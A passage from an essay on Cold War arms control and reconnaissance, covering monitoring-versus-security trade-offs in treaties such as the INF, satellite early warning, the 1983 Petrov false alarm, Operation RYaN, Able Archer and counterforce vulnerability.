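When arming becomes twice as likely to succeed, the watching state has to catch more than nine in ten attempts instead of about four in ten. In the bottom row, even catching every attempt is not enough, because the gain from cheating is larger than the whole reward for complying.

That last result seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman, who conclude that some level of monitoring would always support an agreement if openness carried no military risk. But they assume that each round is too short for much arming, and a λ of 0.3 doesn't fit that assumption. The example also holds S and G fixed, although in the full model both depend on how quickly a state can arm.

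If the watching state could instead look and respond three times as often, the same weapons programme would have only about a 0.11 chance of succeeding between looks, and the watching state would need to detect about half of the attempts each time. A state that can respond quickly does not need to detect attempts as reliably. Slow arming helps in the same way, which is why Corona's delays had mattered so little for counting missile sites.

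### How a state can be too open

If satellites and spies are not good enough, the watched state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But then the watching state must still prefer the agreement to attacking, or building up its own forces, with the help of what its inspectors have learned. The watched state must also prefer the agreement to expelling the inspectors and arming openly. Both can be satisfied only if

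1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Here W is what the watching state would get from a conflict if it used the information from inspections. N is what the watched state would get once newly armed, and V is what it would get without an agreement. The settlement is worth 1 in each round, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ) over time. The 1 on the left is the value of the current round, when neither state has yet broken the agreement. More intrusive inspections raise W, and the condition fails if W rises far enough.

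A simpler invented example ignores discounting. Suppose peace is worth 100 to the two states together. The watched state could get 40 by expelling the inspectors and arming, and the watching state could get 50 by attacking with what it already knows. An agreement must give each state at least that much, which leaves 10 to share. If inspections raise the value of attacking to 55, an agreement is still possible. If they raise it to 65, no agreement can satisfy both states, because they would need at least 105 between them.

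Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement is the least monitoring that would deter cheating, and their security requirement is the most monitoring that the watched state can safely allow. An agreement with inspectors is possible only when the first is less than the second.

Detecting violations takes more monitoring when weapons are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and a state will accept less monitoring when it keeps other secrets close to the weapons that inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into bombs. States produce the material slowly in a few large plants, but they could make bombs at many military bases and disguise the work as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspectors would therefore have to enter all of those bases.

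### The failed freeze of 1964 and the agreement of 1972

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. The Soviets rejected the inspections, but the Americans had not yet worked out what they wanted. The State Department's *Summary of Actions*, from a meeting of senior officials that June, lists four unresolved issues: how to control launchers, how far to limit research and prototype testing, what to count as a missile defence, and whether spot inspections would need aerial surveillance.

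According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials also feared that inspectors checking missile warheads would learn about American designs. The officials concluded that inspections of production plants were against American interests, and that they could not judge Soviet compliance without more observation. One senior official told the journalist John Newhouse that inspecting inventories was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians.

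In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which let each side monitor the other well enough on its own. Their account oversimplifies the timing, because Corona satellites had already helped disprove the missile gap by 1961. Satellite coverage and analysts' confidence in it then improved after 1964. Limiting launchers instead of missiles also made monitoring easier.

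At least two other explanations are possible. One is that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviets behind, as Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote. Moscow could have refused for that reason even if it had not minded inspectors at all. By 1972 the Soviets had more land-based launchers than the United States.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that Soviet missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart during the 1960s. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the missile force, so an observer could not easily distinguish a civilian rocket from a weapon. By the late 1960s the Soviets were putting their missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. A 1971 American estimate distinguished the two by these visible differences.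 Satellites might therefore have been able to tell missiles from space rockets without better cameras.

All these changes happened within the same eight years, so the comparison cannot show which was decisive. Better observation and more easily recognised rockets probably explain why Washington stopped asking for inspectors. The Soviet build-up explains why Moscow became interested in a freeze at least as well as they do.

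### Two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach targets across Europe. The American Pershing II could strike the leadership in Moscow after a very short flight. Both missiles gave little warning, which added to the incentive to strike first. Their launchers could move at night, out of sight of satellites, and were far easier to hide than silos.

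In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. The Soviets thought inspectors would use the visits to study weapons the treaty did not cover. The SS-20 came from the same factory as the SS-25, an intercontinental missile they meant to keep. Soviet inspections would have exposed American stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods just as much, but this hardly mattered to American officials as long as the Soviets were sure to refuse. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because a Soviet refusal gave them the moral high ground.

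Then the Soviets began to agree to inspections. In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed highly intrusive verification to the American secretary of state, George Shultz. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, when the Americans had asked only to post them at the gates. Some of these offers may have been bluffs, but they made American officials consider what it would mean to have Soviet inspectors in American plants. Critics called the American position the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect even the factory that made the cereal. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspections.

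By then American engineers had been working on a narrower kind of inspection. After the talks broke down in late 1983, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, how inspectors might monitor the gates of a missile factory. By 1986 Sandia was designing specific equipment, and it built a full-scale site to test the designs. The treaty eventually placed American inspectors outside the plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors outside a plant at Magna, Utah.

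The SS-20 and the SS-25 were hard to tell apart at Votkinsk because they had the same first stage and looked alike from outside, but their second stages were different sizes. According to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, if a missile leaving the plant was longer than a limit set under the treaty, its rail car could go through an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of the second stage. The American inspectors could then tell whether the missile was an SS-20 without opening the canister or learning how the SS-25 worked.

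CargoScan gave the Americans much less information than they had first demanded, and they knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it met the minimum needed for monitoring and stayed under the ceiling set by security. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it came into force the following June, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty*. Inspectors also checked the declared missiles, watched their destruction, confirmed that bases had closed and made visits at short notice. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the inspections were due to end after a set period, which limited how long each side could study the other's bases.

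The two governments had to negotiate further before the scanner could be used, because the Soviets wanted to be sure that it collected no more than agreed. American experts had to explain the technology to them, and in December 1989 the governments signed a memorandum on the equipment for both gates. In March 1990 they disagreed over whether CargoScan was ready. Lifflander (2015), in *The Moscow Times*, describes a missile's departure from Votkinsk during this "missile crisis" as a rare low point for the treaty. The Soviets also complained at some stage that the images were several centimetres larger than allowed. The two sides changed the procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of March, according to the history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

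Moscow accepted inspectors partly because of the technology and partly because Soviet leaders had changed their minds about what inspectors would find. At an August 1986 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that inspecting conventional forces would be useful because the Soviets would learn about American forces too. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would find weak and disorganised Soviet divisions and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspection had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

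Khrushchev had feared that revealing weakness would invite an attack. By 1986 the leaders around Gorbachev thought that exposure would embarrass the generals but barely change the balance of power. Inspections could even help Gorbachev supervise his own arms industry. According to Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, earlier Soviet leaders had also worried that openness to Western audiences would make their own citizens doubt the system.

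This evidence supports Coe and Vaynman's theory, since it shows people arguing about the risks of inspection before the government accepted it. It also reveals a weakness in the theory. The ceiling depends on what leaders believe, which can change even when the weapons and inspection technology stay the same. Without records of those beliefs, historians may be tempted to infer from the agreement alone that the trade-off was mild.

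### Warships between the wars, and Iraq

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would hear about any new one. Small violations of the tonnage limits might escape notice, but the Admiralty did not think they mattered much.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so France insisted on inspectors. Britain refused them partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers worried that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. Inspections can evidently weaken a country by what they reveal to its allies as well as its enemies.

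Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing international inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. But he also lived in the palaces, and the Office guarded him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had something to hide, much as Western governments had interpreted the Soviet refusal of Open Skies.

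Coe and Vaynman go further and say that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. This is harder to accept, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the United States would have had to give up trying to remove Saddam. They also calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

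### Domestic politics and the wish to win

Scholars often blame the shortage of arms control agreements on domestic politics, especially the influence of Americans who expected the Soviets to cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that these skeptics and their opponents mainly disagreed about how likely cheating was and how much it would matter. If openness had carried no military risk, both governments could have accepted whatever monitoring the most suspicious group demanded. This argument works well for skeptics whose real objection was the risk of cheating, but less well for officials who wanted to keep competing because they expected to win.

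Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds such officials in the Nixon administration. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce far better missile defences than the Soviets could build, and they wanted a dozen sites. In August 1969 the first phase passed the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, and the two men concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest any time soon. They then supported a strict limit, which would hold the Soviets to what Congress was willing to fund for the United States. When they thought Congress might pay for more, the Pentagon started asking for four American sites to one Soviet, but the ABM Treaty allowed each side two.

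Laird and Packard's position on testing fits Coe and Vaynman's argument least well. A complete ban on missile defences would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. If monitoring had been their main concern, they would have had reason to prefer the complete ban.

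Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government seeking superiority should want to get it as cheaply as possible, by bargaining instead of building weapons. But such a bargain requires the rivals to have similar expectations about who would win the race, and the Soviets had no reason to concede a victory that only Laird and Packard foresaw. Monitoring probably does more to explain which limits were practical, while competition helps explain which of those limits each government wanted. Both had worked against a ban on multiple warheads.

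The state of relations between the superpowers is a weaker explanation. Egel and Vaynman observe that the 1972 agreements came during a thaw, whereas the two governments negotiated the INF Treaty amid serious tension. They signed it while the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was unresolved.

### Better sensors can make agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman suggest that better technology should help rivals reach agreements, because it lets them see more without inspectors. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) qualifies this. A sensor that improves unilateral monitoring does make agreements easier, since each side could watch the other in the same way without an agreement. But a better sensor inside the watched state's territory may collect other secrets along with the evidence of compliance.

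Inside a host's territory, the main question is whether the watching state can limit what its equipment collects and prove that it has done so. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. A host can decide where a human inspector goes and for how long, but cannot stop the inspector from looking around or check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera, by contrast, can be limited to a set view and resolution. To prove these limits, however, the watching state may have to reveal how its equipment works, so an old and familiar device can be more acceptable than an advanced one.

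Vaynman rates small satellites highest. Companies and universities owned most of the nearly one thousand very small satellites operating by April 2021. A government can use a commercial picture to accuse a cheater publicly without revealing what its own spy satellites can do, something American officials struggled to do in the 1970s. Drones could help from outside, but a country that invited them in would have difficulty making sure they kept to the agreed route.

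Vaynman is most pessimistic about artificial intelligence (AI) as a monitoring tool. AI could search huge numbers of images for mobile missiles, but the watched state would no longer know which harmless-looking details its rival could combine into something useful. The rival would be reluctant to explain its software, and might not fully understand it. A cheater could also use AI to make fake images or disguise equipment from automated searches.

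New technology can also make concealment easier. If it helps a state hide forbidden weapons, its rival will demand more access, but a state that can use it to protect unrelated secrets can more safely allow access. Vaynman thinks most new methods of concealment would do both, which makes their overall effect hard to predict.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

Inspectors used CargoScan to tell one missile from another. Many agreements require the harder task of telling weapons from civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies, asking whether an observer can tell the military version of each from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If a technology is in wide use, an inspector checking one weapon will probably learn about many other things.

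| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | Long-range missiles after 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft and artillery: agreements with no inspectors or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

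Inspectors can sometimes make up for poor visibility from outside, as the case of nuclear material shows. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and satellites can find the building but usually cannot tell what goes on inside. Nuclear plants tend to stand apart from other military and industrial work, so inspectors there learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention any wider military danger. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb, because Moscow would then have less reason to launch a preventive strike.

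Satellites became harder to judge from outside. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. During the 1970s armies and businesses began to depend on them, and new spacecraft could approach and dock with one another, so a craft that could repair a satellite could also wreck it. In the talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked for limits on the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed to try would reveal too much about American satellites. Further talks in the late 1980s also failed, although by then the two governments were agreeing to inspections of missiles.

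Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of poor visibility and wide use a "dead zone" for arms control. The one major treaty they find there, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems. The pattern is suggestive, but they assigned only five technologies to the dead zone, and they judged when each one entered it already knowing which negotiations had failed. Declassified intelligence reports support their dates for rockets and satellites, which makes those two cases more convincing than the overall count.

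They expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too, and suggest that rivals might do better to restrict how governments use such technologies than who may have them. An observer could then look for forbidden actions without examining the equipment, but would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

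## Whether satellites made war less likely, and why fear returned in the 1980s

The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, and from the early 1960s each could photograph the other's forces from orbit. The American historian John Lewis Gaddis thought the two facts were connected. In his essay *The Long Peace* (1986), which Mingst and Snyder (2004) reprint in *Essential Readings in World Politics*, he argued that governments usually start wars because they expect to win, that they have often misjudged the enemy, and that satellites made this mistake less likely. He suggested that this "reconnaissance revolution" might rival the nuclear one in importance.

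The satellites could do this only because each side let the other's pass overhead. Gaddis later called the arrangement a "reconnaissance satellite regime", a set of unwritten rules that both governments kept because they found them useful. Both had some ability to break those rules. An essay on E-International Relations, a website for politics students, quotes Gaddis's view that Moscow tolerated the satellites in peacetime but wanted to be able to destroy them in wartime.

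Gaddis considered nuclear deterrence more important than reconnaissance in preventing war. He also thought it helped that only two states dominated world politics, that they were on opposite sides of the earth, and that neither depended on trade with the other.

Muszyński-Sulima argues that satellites ended serious American talk of preventive war and made surprise attack obsolete. This is a stronger claim than Gaddis makes, and it rests on better documents. Gaddis wrote before the US government declassified Corona in 1995. He did not know the programme existed and based his case on Samos, a short-lived project that produced little intelligence.

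His best example comes from the Cuban missile crisis. Corona photographs of Eastern Europe showed that some of the Soviet Union's allies were raising the readiness of their forces only slightly. Kennedy's advisers concluded that Moscow was not preparing for a major war, which calmed the government at a moment when fear could have done great harm.

Other parts of his argument are weaker. American military spending fell as a share of national income between about 1962 and 1965, and Muszyński-Sulima gives satellites much of the credit. But his own figures show intercontinental missiles rising from 860 to 935 between 1964 and 1965 while bombers fell from 1,100 to 800, which looks as much like replacing bombers with missiles as like restraint. He also relies on the mistaken 1964 forecast in which the CIA assumed that Moscow would not try to catch up because the Americans would see the attempt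 and outbuild it.

Gaddis's list of crises provides a rough check. He named fifteen, from 1946 to 1983, that might have led to war in another age. Eight of them came before Corona returned its first film, and the superpowers avoided war in those too, so satellites cannot have been necessary for peace in the early Cold War, although the U-2 was already flying during the last three of the eight. Satellites may have mattered more later, when both sides had missiles that could arrive in half an hour.

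A long peace may also need less explanation than Gaddis supposed. Siverson and Ward, in a 2002 reply also called *The Long Peace*, warn that selection bias can mislead scholars who study such a period. They found that major powers have often gone 42 years, the length of the period from 1947 to 1989, without fighting one another. Distance probably helped as well. A study of disputes from 1816 to 1980, cited in the E-International Relations essay, found that about a quarter of those between neighbours escalated to war, compared with 2 per cent of those between other countries.

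### A test across many pairs of countries

One rivalry cannot show whether satellites generally make war less likely, because there is nothing to compare it with. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) therefore examines pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010. It records whether the potential aggressor, the potential target or both had reconnaissance satellites, and whether the two countries had a serious militarised dispute. A dispute was militarised if one government threatened, displayed or used force against the other, and serious if it caused many casualties.

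Pairs of countries were significantly less likely to have a serious dispute if either had satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. Early and Gartzke write for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that the protection against attack remained after they allowed for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They add in an article for the politics website Good Authority that a limited test showed a similar benefit from commercial satellite pictures, which became widely available from about 2000.

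A statistically significant effect is one that chance is unlikely to explain, but it can still be small in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that a pair of countries has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious dispute each year. If satellites halved that risk, they would prevent one dispute a year among 2,000 pairs. Real serious disputes are also rare enough for the difference between statistical significance and practical size to matter.

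Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites, unlike most spies, keep working after the other side knows about them. A spy is useful only until someone discovers him, so his government has to keep what he learns secret and may be tempted to save it for an attack. A government can admit to having satellites and keep using them, so anyone planning a large invasion has to assume that the victim will see the troops gathering.

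The same pictures can help an attacker. Early and Gartzke argue that this does not lead to more wars because the weaker side usually makes concessions when everyone knows about a military advantage and nobody can easily remove it. If they are right, satellites may prevent some wars by helping strong countries get what they want without fighting.

The study cannot easily separate the effect of satellites from the effects of their owners' other advantages. The early owners included the United States, the Soviet Union, China, France and Israel, all of which also had nuclear weapons, advanced industries and the money for strong conventional forces. An analyst can control for nuclear weapons and wealth, but so few countries had satellites without these advantages that the data contain little to compare. A country that could afford years of work on a space programme may also have been safer from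 attack to begin with.

Counting pairs of countries makes the evidence look more extensive than it is, because the United States formed a pair with every other country in every year of the study. A very large number of observations therefore depend on the history of one satellite owner. The results also come mainly from conventional conflicts. An army needs days or weeks to assemble where satellites can see it, whereas a missile in a silo may show no outward sign before launch.

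The Gulf War of 1991 shows how one-sided observation can help an attacker. According to the American military study *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, Iraq had been buying French satellite pictures when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. France then stopped selling them, so of the two sides only the United States could routinely photograph the battlefield from space. Its satellites revealed a great deal about Iraqi forces and helped it win.

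Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a harder case for the theory. That January, as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that the loss of surprise could make Vladimir Putin hesitate. They also cautioned that satellites could show what was happening but not why. Russia invaded the following month in full view of commercial satellites. One war does not refute a general tendency, and Gartzke and Early later argued that advance knowledge of Russian movements helped Ukrainian soldiers prepare their defences. But the loss of surprise did not stop Putin, and many people who had seen the satellite images had not believed he would invade.

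Nikita Khrushchev had noticed this limitation sixty years earlier. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) recounts that he told the American ambassador in July 1962 about Soviet satellite photographs he had seen. They showed airfields, factories and even individual planes, but not what the planes were for or what the factories made. He added that a country could always hide essential information.

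### How satellites detect a missile launch

Photographic satellites were too slow to warn of a missile attack, so both superpowers also built satellites that detected heat. A large missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight, but the exhaust is hot enough for an infrared sensor in orbit to detect almost at once. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and ground radars cannot detect it until it rises above the horizon, when about 15 minutes remain.

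The first American system was the Missile Defense Alarm System, or MIDAS. Engineers took the body of a Corona satellite and replaced the camera and film capsule with infrared sensors. They planned a network of twelve satellites more than 2,000 nautical miles up, each in a different orbital plane. The first few satellites had many of the same problems as the early Coronas. According to an official history from the U.S. Space Force, a satellite launched on 9 May 1963 finally detected nine missile launches, and another that July detected some Soviet ground tests.

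MIDAS never provided continuous coverage, and its sensors often mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. The last MIDAS satellite was launched in 1966. Its replacement, the Defense Support Program (DSP), had its first launch in November 1970, according to Spaceflight Now. The DSP satellites orbited about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch the same region continuously. They still had to pick out a missile's exhaust against the Earth's background. *Space-Based Early Warning* (Richelson, 2013) includes documents that record problems with some of the early DSP satellites.

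MIDAS was originally meant to give American bombers time to take off before Soviet missiles hit their bases. This was a fairly safe use of an uncertain warning, because a commander could recall the bombers if the alarm proved false. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, explains that warning satellites also made it possible to launch on warning, which means firing one's own missiles before the enemy's arrive. This can protect missiles in silos whose location the enemy knows. But it gives leaders only minutes to decide whether an attack is real, and because missiles cannot be recalled, a mistake could start a nuclear war.

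Both governments saw some of this danger. In an agreement of 1971 they promised to consult immediately if anything interfered with their warning satellites.

The Soviet satellites, called Oko ("eye"), began flying in 1972. RussianSpaceWeb attributes their unusual orbits to technical difficulties. Each followed a long ellipse that came within 600 kilometres of the Earth and went far out into space at its highest point. From there it viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space, which avoided some of the difficulty of looking straight down at the bright Earth. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a network of ground radars as the other main part of the system.

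Two kinds of sensor are useful because they are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. On 9 November 1979, an American warning centre in Colorado received signs of a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario was running on its live computers. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he did not fully trust the new system and that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The ground radars found nothing. According to the arts website Vital Capacities, the satellites and their computer had misidentified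 sunlight on clouds as missiles, the same error that had affected MIDAS two decades before.

Petrov's decision probably prevented a dangerous scare rather than certain war. In 2022, Podvig's website, Russian strategic nuclear forces, questioned the common claim that he had saved the world. Petrov could not launch missiles, and his commanders would have had the radars as a second source. But he made the decision less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders were already unusually worried about an American attack. He also relied partly on his own idea of what an American attack would look like, which no satellite could supply.

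Russia's current early-warning system still has too few satellites. In January 2026, *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* reported that four might be working. Four could keep all the likely launch areas in view, but detecting launches reliably would probably require ten.

### Operation RYaN

By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders knew far more about American forces than they had in the 1950s, yet they were more afraid of a surprise attack than they had been in years. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American administration was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide search for evidence of these preparations, called Operation RYaN after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

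Satellites could not detect or explain many of the signs that Moscow was looking for. It asked officers in Western capitals to count the lighted windows and parked cars at defence ministries at night, to watch for unusual activity at blood banks and to follow the movements of senior officials. Any of these signs might have an innocent explanation, so an officer needed to know the normal pattern to recognise a change.

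Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later said that officers in the operation who did not believe an attack was coming still reported alarming details, because Moscow had asked for them. Those reports then seemed to justify Moscow's fear. Collecting more information made the Soviet estimate less accurate, because the people collecting it had a reason to leave out their doubts.

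The KGB also used a computer model to score Soviet strength against a US score fixed at 100. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House, reported in 1990 that Soviet analysts considered a score of 60 safe. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. Soviet fear was partly a fear of falling behind, which can lead to preventive war. Accurate photographs could not relieve it, because the United States really was building new weapons.

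Some of those weapons also left leaders less time to decide. NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, a very short flight from Moscow. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan had also announced research into a shield against ballistic missiles, which revived the worry behind the ABM Treaty that a well-defended country might strike first.

### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the change from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet intelligence listened as the staff rehearsed the messages that commanders would send to request and authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and tried out procedures that were new that year. The exercise moved few forces.

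Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert and stopped most routine flying for several days. Leonard Perroots, the head of US Air Force intelligence in Europe, noticed the changes and advised his commander not to raise the American alert in response. The advisory board later called this a fortunate decision, made without knowing how frightened the Soviets might be.

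Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. In May 1984 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. The advisory board disagreed in its 1990 report, saying that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, helped make that report public and thinks the risk was serious.

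The historians Simon Miles and Mark Kramer think later accounts have greatly exaggerated the danger. Kramer has found no sign in the Soviet records that the Politburo discussed Able Archer at the time. Miles argues that RYaN was still far from a working warning system in 1983. Rainer Rupp, an Eastern bloc agent inside NATO headquarters, later said he had reported no preparations for an attack.

The published evidence for a limited Soviet military alert is stronger than the evidence that war was close. Some Soviet units took precautions that they had not taken in earlier exercises, but nobody has produced an order to prepare a first strike. The main risk was that the United States would respond with an alert of its own. If Perroots had recommended one, Soviet analysts would have had to interpret real American preparations at a time when their government feared an attack.

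Israel had made the opposite mistake in October 1973. Its intelligence officers watched Egyptian forces mass along the Suez Canal but mistook the buildup for an exercise until Egypt and Syria attacked. In both cases the observers knew a good deal about the other side's activity but misread it because of what they already believed about its plans.

Reagan learned about Soviet fear largely from human sources. Gordievsky's reports reached Washington through the British, and a week after the exercise Reagan wrote in his diary that the United States should tell the Soviets that nobody intended to attack them. He took a more conciliatory tone in public the following January. The KGB kept its RYaN search going until 1991, despite his reassurances and the absence of an attack.

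### The same pictures located targets

Soviet leaders had good reason to connect reconnaissance with attack. Sislin and Caddell recall that German aircraft had photographed their targets before Germany invaded in June 1941 and devastated the Soviet air force. Gallagher and Steinbruner, in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, point to a RAND report from 1950, before anyone had launched a satellite. RAND predicted that Soviet leaders would see the loss of secrecy as an almost permanent threat to their security, but it also hoped that satellites would eventually make Moscow more cooperative.

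Satellite photographs could show an attacker where a missile silo was, but early missiles often landed too far away to destroy a well-protected one. As missiles became more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s, the same photographs became more useful for planning a counterforce attack. Warning satellites could also help an attacker. The Space Review reports that by the early 1980s the DSP satellites could identify the fields from which missiles had been launched, so a commander could in principle avoid wasting warheads on empty silos.

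The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology has since made retaliatory forces much easier to destroy. By their calculations, a warhead on an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a strongly protected silo in 1985 and about a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For a warhead on a submarine-launched missile, the chance rose from 9 to 80 per cent.

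If thicker concrete no longer protects a missile, its owner has to hide it or keep it moving. Lieber and Press think this is getting harder too. Satellites, drones and other sensors can now watch an area more continuously, collect more kinds of signals and send the results back faster. They conclude that a secure second-strike capability is not permanent, and that countries with small forces are the most vulnerable.

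One reply is that an attacker has to find almost every weapon. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance of destroying all of a country's mobile launchers, assuming that destroying one doesn't affect the chance of destroying another.

| Launchers | If the chance against each is 90% | If the chance against each is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 200 | Almost zero | 13% |

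Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, an attacker facing 50 would have about a four-in-ten chance of missing at least one. The strategist Michael Gerson argues that a successful first strike would therefore need nearly perfect intelligence. The Chinese analyst Li Bin considers American efforts to track China's mobile missiles by radar satellite uncertain at best. The Gulf War supports their caution. American aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles throughout the war, and a later Air Force study could not confirm that they had destroyed a single launcher.

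Supporters of the counterforce argument answer that sensors have improved greatly since 1991, and that an attacker may not need to destroy everything if it also has missile defences. The calculation in the table could also be too reassuring, because launchers often use the same roads, radios and camouflage, and an attacker who learns how to find one may be able to find them all. But it could also be too pessimistic, since a single successful decoy or hiding place could protect a large part of the force.

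Whether satellites made war less likely depends largely on how much risk a leader would accept. A small chance of losing a city should deter a government under no immediate threat, but a government that already expects an attack might accept that chance. The side being watched also has to judge whether its forces are safe, and it may disperse them or put them on higher alert before the observer could actually destroy them.

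### What hidden submarines contributed

Satellites could count missile submarines in port but could not follow them under the sea. The first American submarine armed with Polaris nuclear missiles went on patrol in November 1960, three months after the first Corona film came back. A simple comparison of the years before and after 1960 therefore cannot show whether it was satellites or submarines that made war less likely.

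In the earlier strike-threshold example, satellite pictures mainly changed a government's estimate of whether an attack was coming, while hidden submarines meant that a government had to fear an attack more before striking first would seem worthwhile. Satellites were the main reason American estimates of Soviet missiles fell in 1961, when only a few Polaris submarines were in service. Submarines cannot explain that change because they provided no information about Soviet forces.

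Submarines explain better than satellites why neither side could expect to escape retaliation later in the Cold War. The Soviet Union did not have a submarine force comparable to the American one until the late 1960s. For several years, American satellites could locate much of what the Soviet Union would have used to retaliate, and few of its missiles were well hidden at sea. The United States did not attack during that period, so exposure did not make war inevitable, but a force the United States could not find would have protected the Soviet Union more dependably than American restraint.

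Soviet submarines were not always well hidden either. The US Navy tracked many of them with microphones on the seabed, and in the 1980s it planned to hunt them early in a war. The Soviets responded by building quieter submarines and keeping many of them in northern waters, close to home. American submarines were harder to find, so submarines gave the United States more protection than they gave the Soviet Union.

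Even undetected submarines could not fully relieve the Soviet fear of 1983. Their crews would still need an order to fire, and Soviet leaders worried that an attack might kill the leadership or cut its communications before it could give one. Around 1985 the Soviets put into service a system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if the usual command links failed.

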